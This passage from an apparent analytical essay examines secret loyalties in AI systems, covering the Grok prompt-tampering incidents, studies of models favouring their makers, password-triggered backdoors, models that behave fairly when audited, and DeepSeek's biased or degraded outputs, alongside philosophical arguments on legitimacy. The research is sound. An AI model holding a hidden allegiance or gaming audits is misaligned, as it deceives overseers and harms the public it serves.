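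The logs are consistent with either an accidental loyalty or a planted one. If xAI is right, Grok 4's loyalty was accidental and falls outside the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. If someone at xAI trained the model to defer to Musk, the loyalty would be planted, and badly concealed. The remedy would also differ, since a new line in the prompt may be enough to correct a bad inference by the model. It would do nothing about an employee who is willing to plant a loyalty and still has access to the training data. Only xAI has the records that could show which explanation is correct.

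### Earlier changes to Grok's instructions

Two other incidents in 2025 did involve deliberate instructions. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told the model to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This is the clearest of the Grok incidents because the instruction named the people it protected. Finke and Casper cite Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, who confirmed the change. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

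On 14 May, Grok's account on X began raising the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing the model to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not publicly name the person, but it promised tighter review of such changes and began publishing its system prompts. The intent is clearer than in July, because somebody wrote the instruction, but the allegiance is less clear. The instruction promoted a position Musk himself had voiced, and without knowing who wrote it we can't say whether it was meant to please Musk, embarrass xAI or simply spread the claim.

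The May change lasted only hours because it was clumsy and affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, people might have mistaken it for ordinary political bias.

### Do current models favour their makers?

Finding subtler favouritism requires an experiment. Finke and Casper's study of corporate favouritism is the most careful so far, and they registered its hypotheses and methods before running it. They used 25 question templates to ask the models about the 206 unflattering stories, for example whether an article seemed correct or how it reflected on the company and its chief executive. Other AI models then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness.

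A simple average would mislead, because some models are kinder to everybody and some companies have done worse things. The study therefore fits an equation that can be written roughly as

score = average + model + story + judge + template + θ × own + error,

where *own* is ½ when the story concerns the model's maker and −½ otherwise. Each of the other terms absorbs one source of difference, such as a lenient judge or a particularly damning story. What remains, θ, is the favouritism score mentioned earlier, where 1 means complete favouritism.

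| Maker | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. Asked how a reader should change their behaviour towards xAI as a result, Grok 4.3 advised no change and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". (Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, so it is not typical.)

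Finke and Casper checked whether the AI judges favoured their own makers too, and found no such effect. A more serious problem is that the models being judged may have known they were being tested. Two Claude models voiced this suspicion in at least 23 answers, for instance by saying that the user might be checking whether they would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic. For all four companies whose models showed clear partiality, the newest model showed the least. Developers may be fixing the problem, newer models may be better at recognising a test, or the pattern may be a coincidence.

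*Value Leakage* used a narrower task and found less. Each model repeated the probability estimate described earlier, with its own maker's name attached to the post 3,000 times, one of five other companies' names 15,000 times and no name 3,000 times. The two GPT models gave OpenAI no advantage. This is compatible with Finke and Casper's result, since θ is small for OpenAI's models and a single number leaves less room for spin than a discussion of a scandal. But an auditor who had run only the probability test would have found no favoritism toward OpenAI in its models.

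Neither study isolates loyalty to an owner as a person, since even Finke and Casper's score combines questions about the company with questions about its chief executive. Both studies needed thousands of answers, far more than any one user would see. Bias in the bid-ranking system would also be hard to detect from a few cases. If the biased system puts the faction's firm first in 60% of near-ties, and an unbiased one would do so in half, an auditor would need about 200 near-ties to have a good chance of distinguishing the bias from luck. At 100 near-ties a year, that would take two years, even if the auditor already suspected the right firm.

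### What exposed them

Charles and Crypto AG both aroused suspicion, but their conduct wasn't enough to prove a hidden allegiance. Parliament saw that the king was oddly close to France, but he denied everything. The Swiss police saw that something was wrong with the company but couldn't find out what. In both cases the proof was a document held by people who had benefited from the secret, and it came out after they died or when someone leaked it.

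The Swiss case is the more worrying for AI because the secret was kept long after it was discovered. Swiss intelligence took 23 years to find out who owned Crypto AG, and the public learned only 26 years later because the service preferred to share in the intelligence the operation produced. A government that finds a foreign loyalty in a widely used AI model might likewise exploit it rather than warn the other users.

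People discovered Grok 4's searches within days because the model displayed its reasoning and anyone with an account could repeat the test. Neither condition is guaranteed in government. A model that ranks bids for a ministry may give only a score and a short justification, and losing bidders can't rerun it with their own questions. A model trained to conceal its loyalty would also be unlikely to name its principal in its visible reasoning.

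None of these cases closely matches an AI system with a planted loyalty and governing power. Charles had governing power, but he was a man with his own plans who could break his promise to Louis. Crypto AG's machines had a planted, well-hidden weakness, but they made no decisions and could not adapt to what a customer was doing. Grok 4 comes closest technically, but it governed nobody and hid very little.

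We can count only the allegiances that somebody exposed, so a handful of known cases is consistent with a handful in total or with hundreds. We also can't average the delays of 101 years, 50 years and two days to estimate how long a secret lasts, because the secrets that have lasted longest are missing from the sample. This particularly affects the AI cases, because chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022 and every case we know about had to come out within a few years. If a model released in 2023 had a loyalty that stayed hidden as long as Crypto AG's, we probably wouldn't hear about it until the 2070s.

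## Does a hidden objective make an AI's rule illegitimate even if it governs well?

Suppose a planted loyalty stayed hidden until the 2070s while the country prospered. The roads lasted, the hospital software worked, and when the secret came out, nobody could name a contract that had gone badly. Many citizens would still feel cheated. Whether they would be right depends on whether good results are enough to make a government legitimate.

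A government is *legitimate*, roughly, when it has the right to rule and uses its power properly. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates legitimacy from good results by judging power on three standards: what it is used for (*substantive justification*), how it is used (*procedural legitimacy*), and who uses it (*proper authority*). Officials meet the procedural standard when they stay within set limits, follow rules that everyone can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who can challenge or replace them. They have proper authority when the public has authorized them through a democratic process.

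The bid-ranker might produce good results and still fall short on procedure and authority. Its bias affects only near-ties, so the public may get equally good roads. But it treats almost identical bids differently because of a fact that isn't in the published criteria. The law also gave the choice to the ministry, so the faction is making part of a decision that nobody authorised it to make.

The losing firm has only a modest grievance, since it had no right to win a near-tie. Lazar argues that in cases like this the political community has the clearer complaint, because it has a right to decide who exercises power over it and how. Taxpayers who never bid have lost some of that control, even if they got a good road.

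### Kant's publicity test

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant proposed a quick way to detect unjust policies, which is to imagine announcing the *maxim* of an action, meaning the principle on which someone acts. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". A maxim shows this incompatibility if announcing it would defeat the person's own purpose or provoke everyone's opposition.

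The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the publicity test is hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything, and that its audience is an ideal, rational public. The test can only rule maxims out, so a maxim that passes may still be unjust.

Announcing the maxim "govern for the public, but prefer faction X whenever this will not be noticed" would defeat its purpose. If the ministry printed it in its next call for tenders, the first half would cause no trouble, but the second would lead rival firms to demand the scores from every close contest and auditors to start collecting near-ties. Soon the preference could escape notice in only a few cases, and the ministry would probably have to switch the system off.

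The opposition would not be universal, because faction X's own firms would welcome the maxim. But an ideal public would judge it without regard to which faction was X, and on those terms even X's supporters have reason to reject it.

This does not yet show that the maxim is unjust. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but nobody would conclude that the raid was wrong. The philosopher David Luban has suggested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if whatever frustrates the plan rests at least partly on morally good grounds. The mafiosi have no such grounds for hiding, but the firms and taxpayers who would stop the tilt do, because the ministry had promised to judge bids on their merits. The maxim therefore still fails under Luban's condition.

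A defender could try rewording the secret policy so that it could be made public. Suppose courts really aim at social peace but let people believe the goal is justice, because people then accept verdicts more readily. Announcing that policy would ruin it, but the courts could announce a vaguer one, that officials may disguise one legitimate goal as another when this serves the first goal best. Kant never specified how general a maxim should be, and this is a serious weakness, because almost any secret policy has some bland description that would survive publication. This helps the faction less than one might expect, though, because even the bland version refers to *legitimate* goals, and a public that went through the list would strike out "the advantage of faction X". The faction would have to claim that its advantage is a means to some goal that remains on the list.

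Kant also gave an affirmative formula, which *Publicity (I)* (2009), a blog post on Kant's political philosophy, notes that the encyclopedia leaves out. Maxims that *need* publicity in order to achieve their end agree with both justice and politics. Kant's thought was that a policy which works only when everybody knows about it must suit the public's own ends and must earn the public's trust. "Rank bids only on the published criteria" is a maxim of this kind, because firms can't compete on criteria they have never seen. The preference for faction X needs ignorance, so the formula gives it no support. (This alone would not condemn it, since plenty of harmless policies work equally well whether or not anyone has heard of them.)

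Kant's publicity test condemns as unjust any plan that must be kept secret to succeed, but he conceded that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide their plans. A faction that nobody could remove might lose nothing by publishing its preference, so an openly partisan AI could pass the test and still be unjust.

### Rawls and actual knowledge

A minister could apply Kant's test alone, but John Rawls, the twentieth-century American philosopher, wanted citizens to actually know the rules they live under, to know that the others know them, and so on. Rawls was writing about the principles of justice for a society's main institutions, so applying his condition to a procurement system is an extension, but it seems fair to apply it to an AI system that carries out the law.

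The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Rawls's idea of public rules into three requirements. The rules' success must not depend on anyone's ignorance. The rules must be definite and accessible enough for people to know what they require. And other people must be able to verify that everyone is complying. The bid-ranker's loyalty violates the first requirement. An honest bid-ranker could still violate the third if nobody outside the ministry could confirm that it was honest.

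Verification doesn't have to cover every case. A ministry could publish all its near-ties and their winners, and outsiders could look for a pattern without being able to say which awards were tainted. This would work reasonably well against a steady bias, but not against a loyalty activated by a password, because there would be no pattern until someone used it.

Rawls's followers have given several arguments for public rules. One is that people are politically autonomous only if they can understand and endorse the constraints on them. Another is that citizens are like the members of an orchestra, who can't enjoy a joint performance if they can't hear one another play. Both arguments count against a secret loyalty from the day someone installs it. A third argument, that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just, is weaker here, because people could see a secretly loyal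 system as just, and support it, for as long as the secret lasted.

### The case for secrecy

Some utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, think it can be right to govern by principles that the public doesn't know. The classic statement is in *Methods of Ethics*, by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He observes that a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army would break. Some breaches of moral rules similarly do good only while few people commit them, and publicity could lead many others to copy them. Sidgwick therefore accepted that an act could be right in "comparative secrecy" and wrong in the open. He even accepted that this doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", meaning that only a few should know it.

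Bernard Williams, a later British philosopher, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick against the charge in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. In one of their examples, a deserter facing a mandatory life sentence begs for mercy because he has two small children. The general posts him behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the records destroyed. Other fathers might desert if the army knew, but because the mercy stays secret, the children keep their father and nobody is worse off.

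De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could let one patient die on the operating table and use the organs to save four others. They accept that killing the patient would be right if it stayed perfectly secret. They add that in the real world it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

Rawls and Bernard Gert make publicity part of the definition of a moral principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that whether an act can be right only because it stays secret needs a moral argument and can't be settled by definition. This is a good reply to Gert, but even if an individual can have secret moral reasons, it doesn't follow that a state may rule by them.

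Brad Hooker thinks morality consists of the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, and he calls esoteric morality paternalistic duplicity. But he allows people to break the rules to prevent a disaster, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that the disaster may be avoidable only if nobody learns about the exception. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker answers that moral rules have to be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others. He also finds it odd that, on the opposing view, an act could be right even though everyone else was right to blame and punish the person who did it.

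These arguments do little to justify a secretly planted loyalty. The general conceals a method but aims at everybody's good, whereas the planted loyalty is to a faction. To use Sidgwick's defence, the faction would have to believe that its own success is best for the whole country, which ruling groups find easy to believe. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves describe colonial administrators who discuss policy with each other and with the imperial government, but never with the people they rule, and come to think that whatever suits the empire is best. They also hold that anyone who acts on a secret morality must be willing for others to do the same in similar circumstances. The faction would therefore have to accept that rival factions may secretly plant loyalties of their own, and it is hard to imagine it agreeing to that.

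Sidgwick thought such cases were rare, and that people who relax a moral rule for their own circle mostly do so for their own convenience. The general makes one exception for one soldier, but a model that makes an exception in near-ties will do so every time, in every ministry that uses it. Its exceptions are therefore more like the army crossing the bridge than the lone traveller crossing it.

Secrecy also damages trust. De Lazari-Radek and Singer count the value of trust among several reasons why utilitarians should usually favour openness, along with the benefit of outside criticism and the tendency of elites to justify their own privileges. A critic who had debated Singer noticed that he now recommended giving about 10% of income to charity, when he had once demanded far more. After reading the defence of esoteric morality, the critic concluded in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer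 was "all but certain" to be feigning moderation for the greater good. Singer may be sincere, but it is hard for him to prove it. A government that had once admitted to planting a loyalty for the public's benefit would face the same difficulty every time it denied planting another.

### Consent, accountability and domination

According to Lazar, authorising someone to rule is similar to consenting. Authorisation makes it permissible for officials to do things that would otherwise be wrong. But consent counts for little if people don't know what they are consenting to, and they can't withdraw it from someone whose role they have never heard of. The public accepted a bid-ranker as a system for comparing price, quality and delivery. It never agreed to let the faction influence the result, and it can't vote to end that influence.

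Lazar illustrates the point with a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, informs them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. The constable can't show you any authority, and Lazar doubts that you have been given a reason to obey. The faction's position is worse, because the town at least voted to have constables.

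Human agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty that may not bind AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that because an AI agent is not human, it seems to be allowed to benefit in secret. The paper's example is a shopping agent whose platform has instructed it to favour certain sellers even when they cost more. The shopper has agreed to use the agent, but not to pay extra for the platform's sake. Citizens usually have only one procurement ministry, so they can't switch to another as a suspicious shopper could switch agents.

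A hidden objective also weakens accountability, because the public ends up blaming the wrong people. Suppose faction X belongs to the governing party, and voters grow tired of that party and remove it. The new ministers inherit the bid-ranker, which keeps favouring X's firms even though the voters have used their strongest sanction. For this reason, Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from each decision back through everyone who authorised it to the public.

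Written rules are only part of such a trail. Australia's Robodebt system sent out thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule Lazar says it should not have applied. The lawyers could find that rule because somebody had written it down. If they had sued over the bid-ranker, they could have obtained every rule in the ministry's files and found nothing about faction X, because the preference exists only in the model's weights.

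Publishing more technical detail doesn't automatically give citizens more control either. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on how governments use algorithms, argues that both general transparency and explanations such as "you would have won if your price had been 3% lower" can leave the public dependent on experts and officials. The second kind of explanation could even mislead a losing bidder, because it might be true but omit that a rival from the faction would have won without lowering its price.

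Under the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, a hidden principal is objectionable even if it never does anything. Pettit argues that people lack freedom when somebody *could* interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. He calls this condition *domination*. For example, a slave with a kind master may go for years without a harsh word but still lives at the master's mercy. Under this theory, the seriousness of a secret loyalty depends on how much its principal could do with it. A loyalty that can only tip decisions between nearly equal options gives the principal limited power over anyone. But if a model governing a country would obey a certain general on hearing a password, the general has dominated the whole country through it since the day it was deployed, even if it has behaved impeccably for ten years.

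Secrecy makes some of this worse, because people can't organise against a master they don't know they have. But it also spares them some of the effects of dependence that Pettit objects to, such as the flattery and self-censorship of those who must keep a powerful person happy, because people don't try to please a faction when they don't know it has power.

Lazar only partly agrees with Pettit. He thinks eliminating every possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable, and he defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the *risk* of it. This is the more practical standard for AI, since no government will ever prove that its systems couldn't serve someone else. The standard still counts against a hidden principal, because people who don't know how officials reach their decisions have to assume a substantial chance that the process is unreliable.

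### When the principal's interests match the public's

One reply is that a hidden objective shouldn't matter if people are better off. Lazar cites the American philosopher Richard Arneson as a defender of *instrumentalism*, the view that the right to exercise power depends only on using it well. To consider the strongest case for this reply, suppose that faction X's firms are excellent builders and that X wants the roads to last because it wants re-election. For ten years, X's interests have coincided with the public's, and the bid-ranker's choices have turned out well.

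An instrumentalist can still object to the loyalty, because it didn't produce the good results. Whenever a faction firm has the better bid, an honest ranker of the same ability would choose it too. The loyalty changes the outcome only when the faction's firm is no better than its rival, so it can harm the public but not help it. The exception is when the public can't get a good bid-ranker without the loyalty. If the only developer able to build one insists on a secret preference for its friends, citizens might be better off with the biased system than with the corrupt officials it replaced. This is the strongest case for a hidden principal, and it is plausible in a country with very corrupt procurement.

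Ten good years also prove less than they seem to. Let *q* be the chance in any year that the interests of the faction and the public come apart, and assume for simplicity that each year is independent. The probability of getting through *t* years without a conflict is

(1 − *q*)^*t*.

If *q*, the yearly chance of a conflict, is 5%, the probability of ten clean years in a row is about 60%. We should therefore expect a spotless record over that period, even though the chance of at least one conflict in the next 20 years is about 64%. An open alliance with the faction would carry the same risk, but voters and auditors would know to watch for diverging interests, which nobody does when the alliance is secret.

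It is also hard to know whether the results have been good. Lazar considers the objection that patients sensibly choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has trials to show what works, reasons for trusting doctors, and doctors whose interests match their patients'. The bid-ranker lacks all of these. The ministry can inspect the road that the faction's firm built, but it can't compare that road with the one the losing firm would have built. The hidden principal also puts shared interests in doubt.

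If someone could guarantee that the interests would never diverge, the instrumentalist would have no objection left, and the disagreement would be about whether self-government has value apart from its results. Lazar thinks it does, and that we would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. He compares living under such a dictator to making every decision by horoscope and, by luck, doing very well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more in charge of their own life. This seems correct, but it is an intuition that a convinced instrumentalist may not share. In practice the two sides can mostly agree, since nobody can give that guarantee.

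Even so, a hidden objective doesn't void everything a government does. Legitimacy comes in degrees, as Lazar says, and a sufficiently important end can sometimes justify power that lacks it, if no less objectionable means would work and we admit that something has been lost. A ministry whose bid-ranker misdirects nine contracts a year has a flawed procurement process, but it still has the right to buy school meals. The problem is much more serious when an army secretly answers to one general.

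### Undisclosed, concealed and unverifiable

So far "hidden" has covered three situations that call for different judgements. An objective is *undisclosed* when nobody has told the public about it or tried to prevent its discovery. For example, a supplier may have trained the bid-ranker to prefer firms with local offices, mentioned this in a manual, and never thought to tell the bidders. An objective is *actively concealed* when someone acts to prevent its discovery, for example by training the model to behave differently under examination or by giving false answers to parliament. It is *disclosed but unverifiable* when the government has stated whom the system serves but outsiders can't check whether that is true.

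Lack of disclosure is the easiest fault to forgive. Lazar asks only that officials be able to explain any decision when the public calls on them to do so. A ministry that hands over the manual on request nearly meets that standard. Concealing the same objective is worse because it shows that someone expected the public to object and decided to deny it the chance.

The unverifiable case is the hardest, and the theories disagree about it. Of these writers, only Lazar was discussing AI, so the entries below are inferences from the writers' general views.

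| Theory | Is a disclosed but unverifiable objective acceptable? | What more would it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | It passes the negative test, if the stated aim is the real one | Nothing, since the test applies to the maxim and not to the evidence for it |
| Rawls | No, because citizens can't tell whether the system complies | A way to check the overall pattern of decisions |
| Lazar | Only in part | Explanations that let a reasonably competent citizen judge how decisions come about and who authorised them |
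| Pettit | No, while anybody could steer the system unchecked | Public power to inspect, contest and switch off |
| Sidgwick | It depends on the consequences, including the damage if the statement proves false | Evidence about those consequences |
| Arneson | Yes, if the system governs well | Nothing, unless another system would govern better |

Rawls and Lazar have the stronger argument. Outsiders cannot tell a true statement from a false one if they have no way to check it. When Charles II offered Parliament his treaties and falsely promised that there were no others, an honest king with one French treaty would have used the same words. Outsiders likewise cannot check an honest ministry's statement about its bid-ranker's objective, and it is uncertain how far training records could solve this problem. But the honest ministry has not deceived anyone, so it would be unfair to call it illegitimate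 in the way that a lying one is. Its claim to legitimacy is better described as still incomplete. Publishing the objective at least gives critics something definite to test and makes it possible to hold officials to their word if later evidence contradicts it.

### Secret means and secret ends

No government can publish everything about how it makes decisions. Procurement depends on some secrecy, since revealing a firm's offer before the deadline would let its rivals undercut it. Military planners can't reveal their targets to the enemy. If an auditor announced which bids would be used to test an AI that ranks them, an AI with a planted loyalty could rank those bids fairly and pass.

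These secrets concern *means*. The public knows the end, whether it is a fair price, national defence or an honest bid-ranker, and could approve in advance a rule that lets officials hide certain details to serve it. Under American freedom-of-information law, an agency can even refuse to confirm that a document exists, which is known as a *Glomar response*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a policy can pass Kant's test if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for secrecy and there are checks on their use. Citizens then know that the agency may hide things and why, even though they don't know what it is hiding.

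A secret loyalty hides an *end*. One way to distinguish it from operational secrecy is to imagine announcing the policy's purpose while withholding every operational detail. A ministry that excludes some suppliers for security reasons could announce that purpose and continue the policy with the list kept confidential, but a ministry that favours suppliers because they belong to faction X could not, even if the list never leaked.

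The obvious abuse is to present the end as a means. A governing faction might claim that national security requires its friends to build the hospitals, and that the reasons are classified. Lazar sensibly answers that officials who can't explain a decision to the whole public must explain it in a secure setting to the representatives whom the public has trusted with oversight. These representatives would need to include people from outside the faction who can see the bids and are free to object, and they would need technical advisers who don't work for the supplier. The Swiss intelligence chiefs who knew about Crypto AG may have had good operational reasons for keeping the story out of the newspapers, but those reasons didn't justify keeping it from the country's political leaders for a quarter of a century.

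## Is an openly declared allegiance better than a concealed one?

If the procurement law openly gave close contests to faction X's firms, their rivals would at least know why they lost. Whether that helps them depends on what people can do with the knowledge. We can test this against real cases, because China and the United States both have written rules about a model's viewpoint. China names the values that models must uphold, while the United States forbids the models it buys from favouring an ideology.

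### China's core socialist values

China's main rule is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image could cover even accurate reporting, such as an account of a bridge collapse.

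The Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that use the technology without offering it to the public, and they probably wouldn't cover a system that ranks bids inside a ministry. They therefore apply more clearly to public chatbots than to the tools officials use to govern. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The authorities can suspend a provider that refuses to correct a breach, prosecute where there is a crime, and take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

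A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets numerical targets for these duties. It lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of them violations of socialist values. It calls on each provider to compile at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, update them weekly, and write at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the listed risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so providers have good reason to follow it. Its English translators, at Georgetown University, doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing fiercely.

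The rules on refusals matter most here. Providers keep one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, national image and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't comply by having the model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss China's political system without harming the national image. Whatever the drafters intended, this rewards a fluent, selective answer over an obvious refusal.

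The same standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. So China openly requires one allegiance and tells providers to remove hidden ones.

The system is growing quickly. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Another 955 applications, which run on a model that another party has filed, had registered with local regulators. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of national filings at 748 ten months earlier.

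### The American neutrality rule

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, including by admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order describes neutral models as ones that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. That is an odd example for a neutrality rule because it singles out one side's views. The budget office's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the example.

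The neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule because of an exception. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If the bid-ranker's preference for faction X were stated in a system prompt that the procurement official could read, it would arguably satisfy this exception (though presumably not procurement law), because the official is the end user. The losing firm would still learn nothing about the preference, since it is not an end user. The principle also doesn't cover a preference that the system picked up by accident from old awards, because it applies only to judgments that developers build in intentionally.

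Under Vought's guidance, agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a model card summarising how the developer trained and tested the model. They may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The guidance does not include a similar request about changes made to please the US government. It advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible. National security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

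Agencies have since carried this out with varying firmness. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers the requirements in a May letter. Harper reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October called compliance mandatory and supplied standard contract wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its neutrality requirement. Its draft clause required AI systems to be neutral and nonpartisan and allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October without the ban on partisan judgments. It asks instead for "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). But the government may still test for "unsolicited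 ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Required stance | Uphold the core socialist values | Be truthful and ideologically neutral |
| Systems covered | Services that generate content for the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| How officials check | Security assessment, filing and inspection | Vendors' documents, and tests if the agency wants them |
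| Penalty | Suspension of the service, or prosecution if there is a crime | Loss of the contract |
| Main gap | Internal use by institutions | National security systems |

China's rules constrain companies much more than America's do. An American company can offer the public as partisan a model as it likes if it gives up federal sales, but a Chinese company can't lawfully offer the public a model that rejects the official values. Both countries' rules are weakest for the systems with the most governing power, and a model that helps command troops could fall outside both.

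### What the models do

People can learn from a public rule which way a model is supposed to lean, but finding out how far it leans, and where, requires measurement. The figures below come from models that have since been replaced, so they are better evidence about how such a lean appears than about any model now in use.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. This political context doesn't make the measurement wrong, but the test looked only for Chinese state narratives, so it couldn't show whether the American models repeat their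 own government's.

For their peer-reviewed study *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each one many times. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. One of them identified Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. This may have been misdirection, or an ordinary error by a model that had never seen accurate text about Liu. Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of developers' choices from that of censored training data by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. Each model's answers differed less between languages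 than Chinese and American models differed from each other. This suggests that developers' choices matter and that censored Chinese text in the training data isn't the whole explanation.

American models have leanings as well. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then judge how favourable each description was. The ratings differed between Chinese and Western models, but also among the Western ones. If models with no official doctrine to follow still rate the same figures differently, a buyer who asks for neutrality will have trouble defining it.

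The most worrying result comes from tests of DeepSeek-R1's code that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025. CrowdStrike used the downloadable weights so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not interfere. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and ran each combination five times. With no such description, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

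CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of other training. Training a model to speak of certain groups as the Party does may teach it to associate their names with bad things generally, and this association may then affect work unrelated to politics. Another possibility is that any unusual detail in a request distracts the model. CrowdStrike found less severe flaws in a website for a football fan club than in a similar one for Uyghurs, which is some evidence against this explanation.

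Chance could account for part of the gap. The figure for each description is based on about 250 programs, so a difference of eight percentage points is a little over two standard errors. Among 121 descriptions, one or two would probably show a gap that large by chance. A consistent pattern across the sensitive names is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

If the side-effect explanation is right, an open allegiance produced an effect as well hidden as many planted ones. China announced the values, but nobody announced that Tibetan utilities would get worse code as a result, and possibly nobody knew. The activation condition would be a customer the Party dislikes.

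### Partly declared allegiances

Someone who reads Article 4 knows that a Chinese chatbot has to favour certain values, but not on which questions it will do so. Providers write the keyword lists and question banks themselves and change them every week or month. The standard's transparency clauses require providers to tell users about a service's limitations and summarise its models, but not to publish the lists.

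Withholding a list of spelling variants that catches people evading a filter can be defended as ordinary operational secrecy, since the goal is public and only the means are secret. That defence fails when a list decides whether mentioning a flood's death toll or a local official's corruption counts as harming the nation's image, because those choices determine what the declared goal means.

Users who get a refusal know there is something to look up elsewhere, but they may not notice when an answer leaves out the sensitive part. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), gave a DeepSeek model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive material, including references to government accountability and civic mobilisation, often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted from the answer or softened. If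 the Chinese standard does push developers from refusals to selective answers, stricter compliance with a public rule makes its effects harder to see.

A developer can also declare an allegiance publicly without the users of its model knowing about it. Suppose a ministry buys a "tender assistant" from a local software firm, which built it on a model whose developer openly follows some state's doctrine. Anyone could read about the doctrine, but the ministry doesn't know the assistant uses that model. In their own market, Chinese regulators sensibly require applications already online to show the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on their product page. But a foreign firm that downloads a Chinese model's weights can give the finished product any name it likes.

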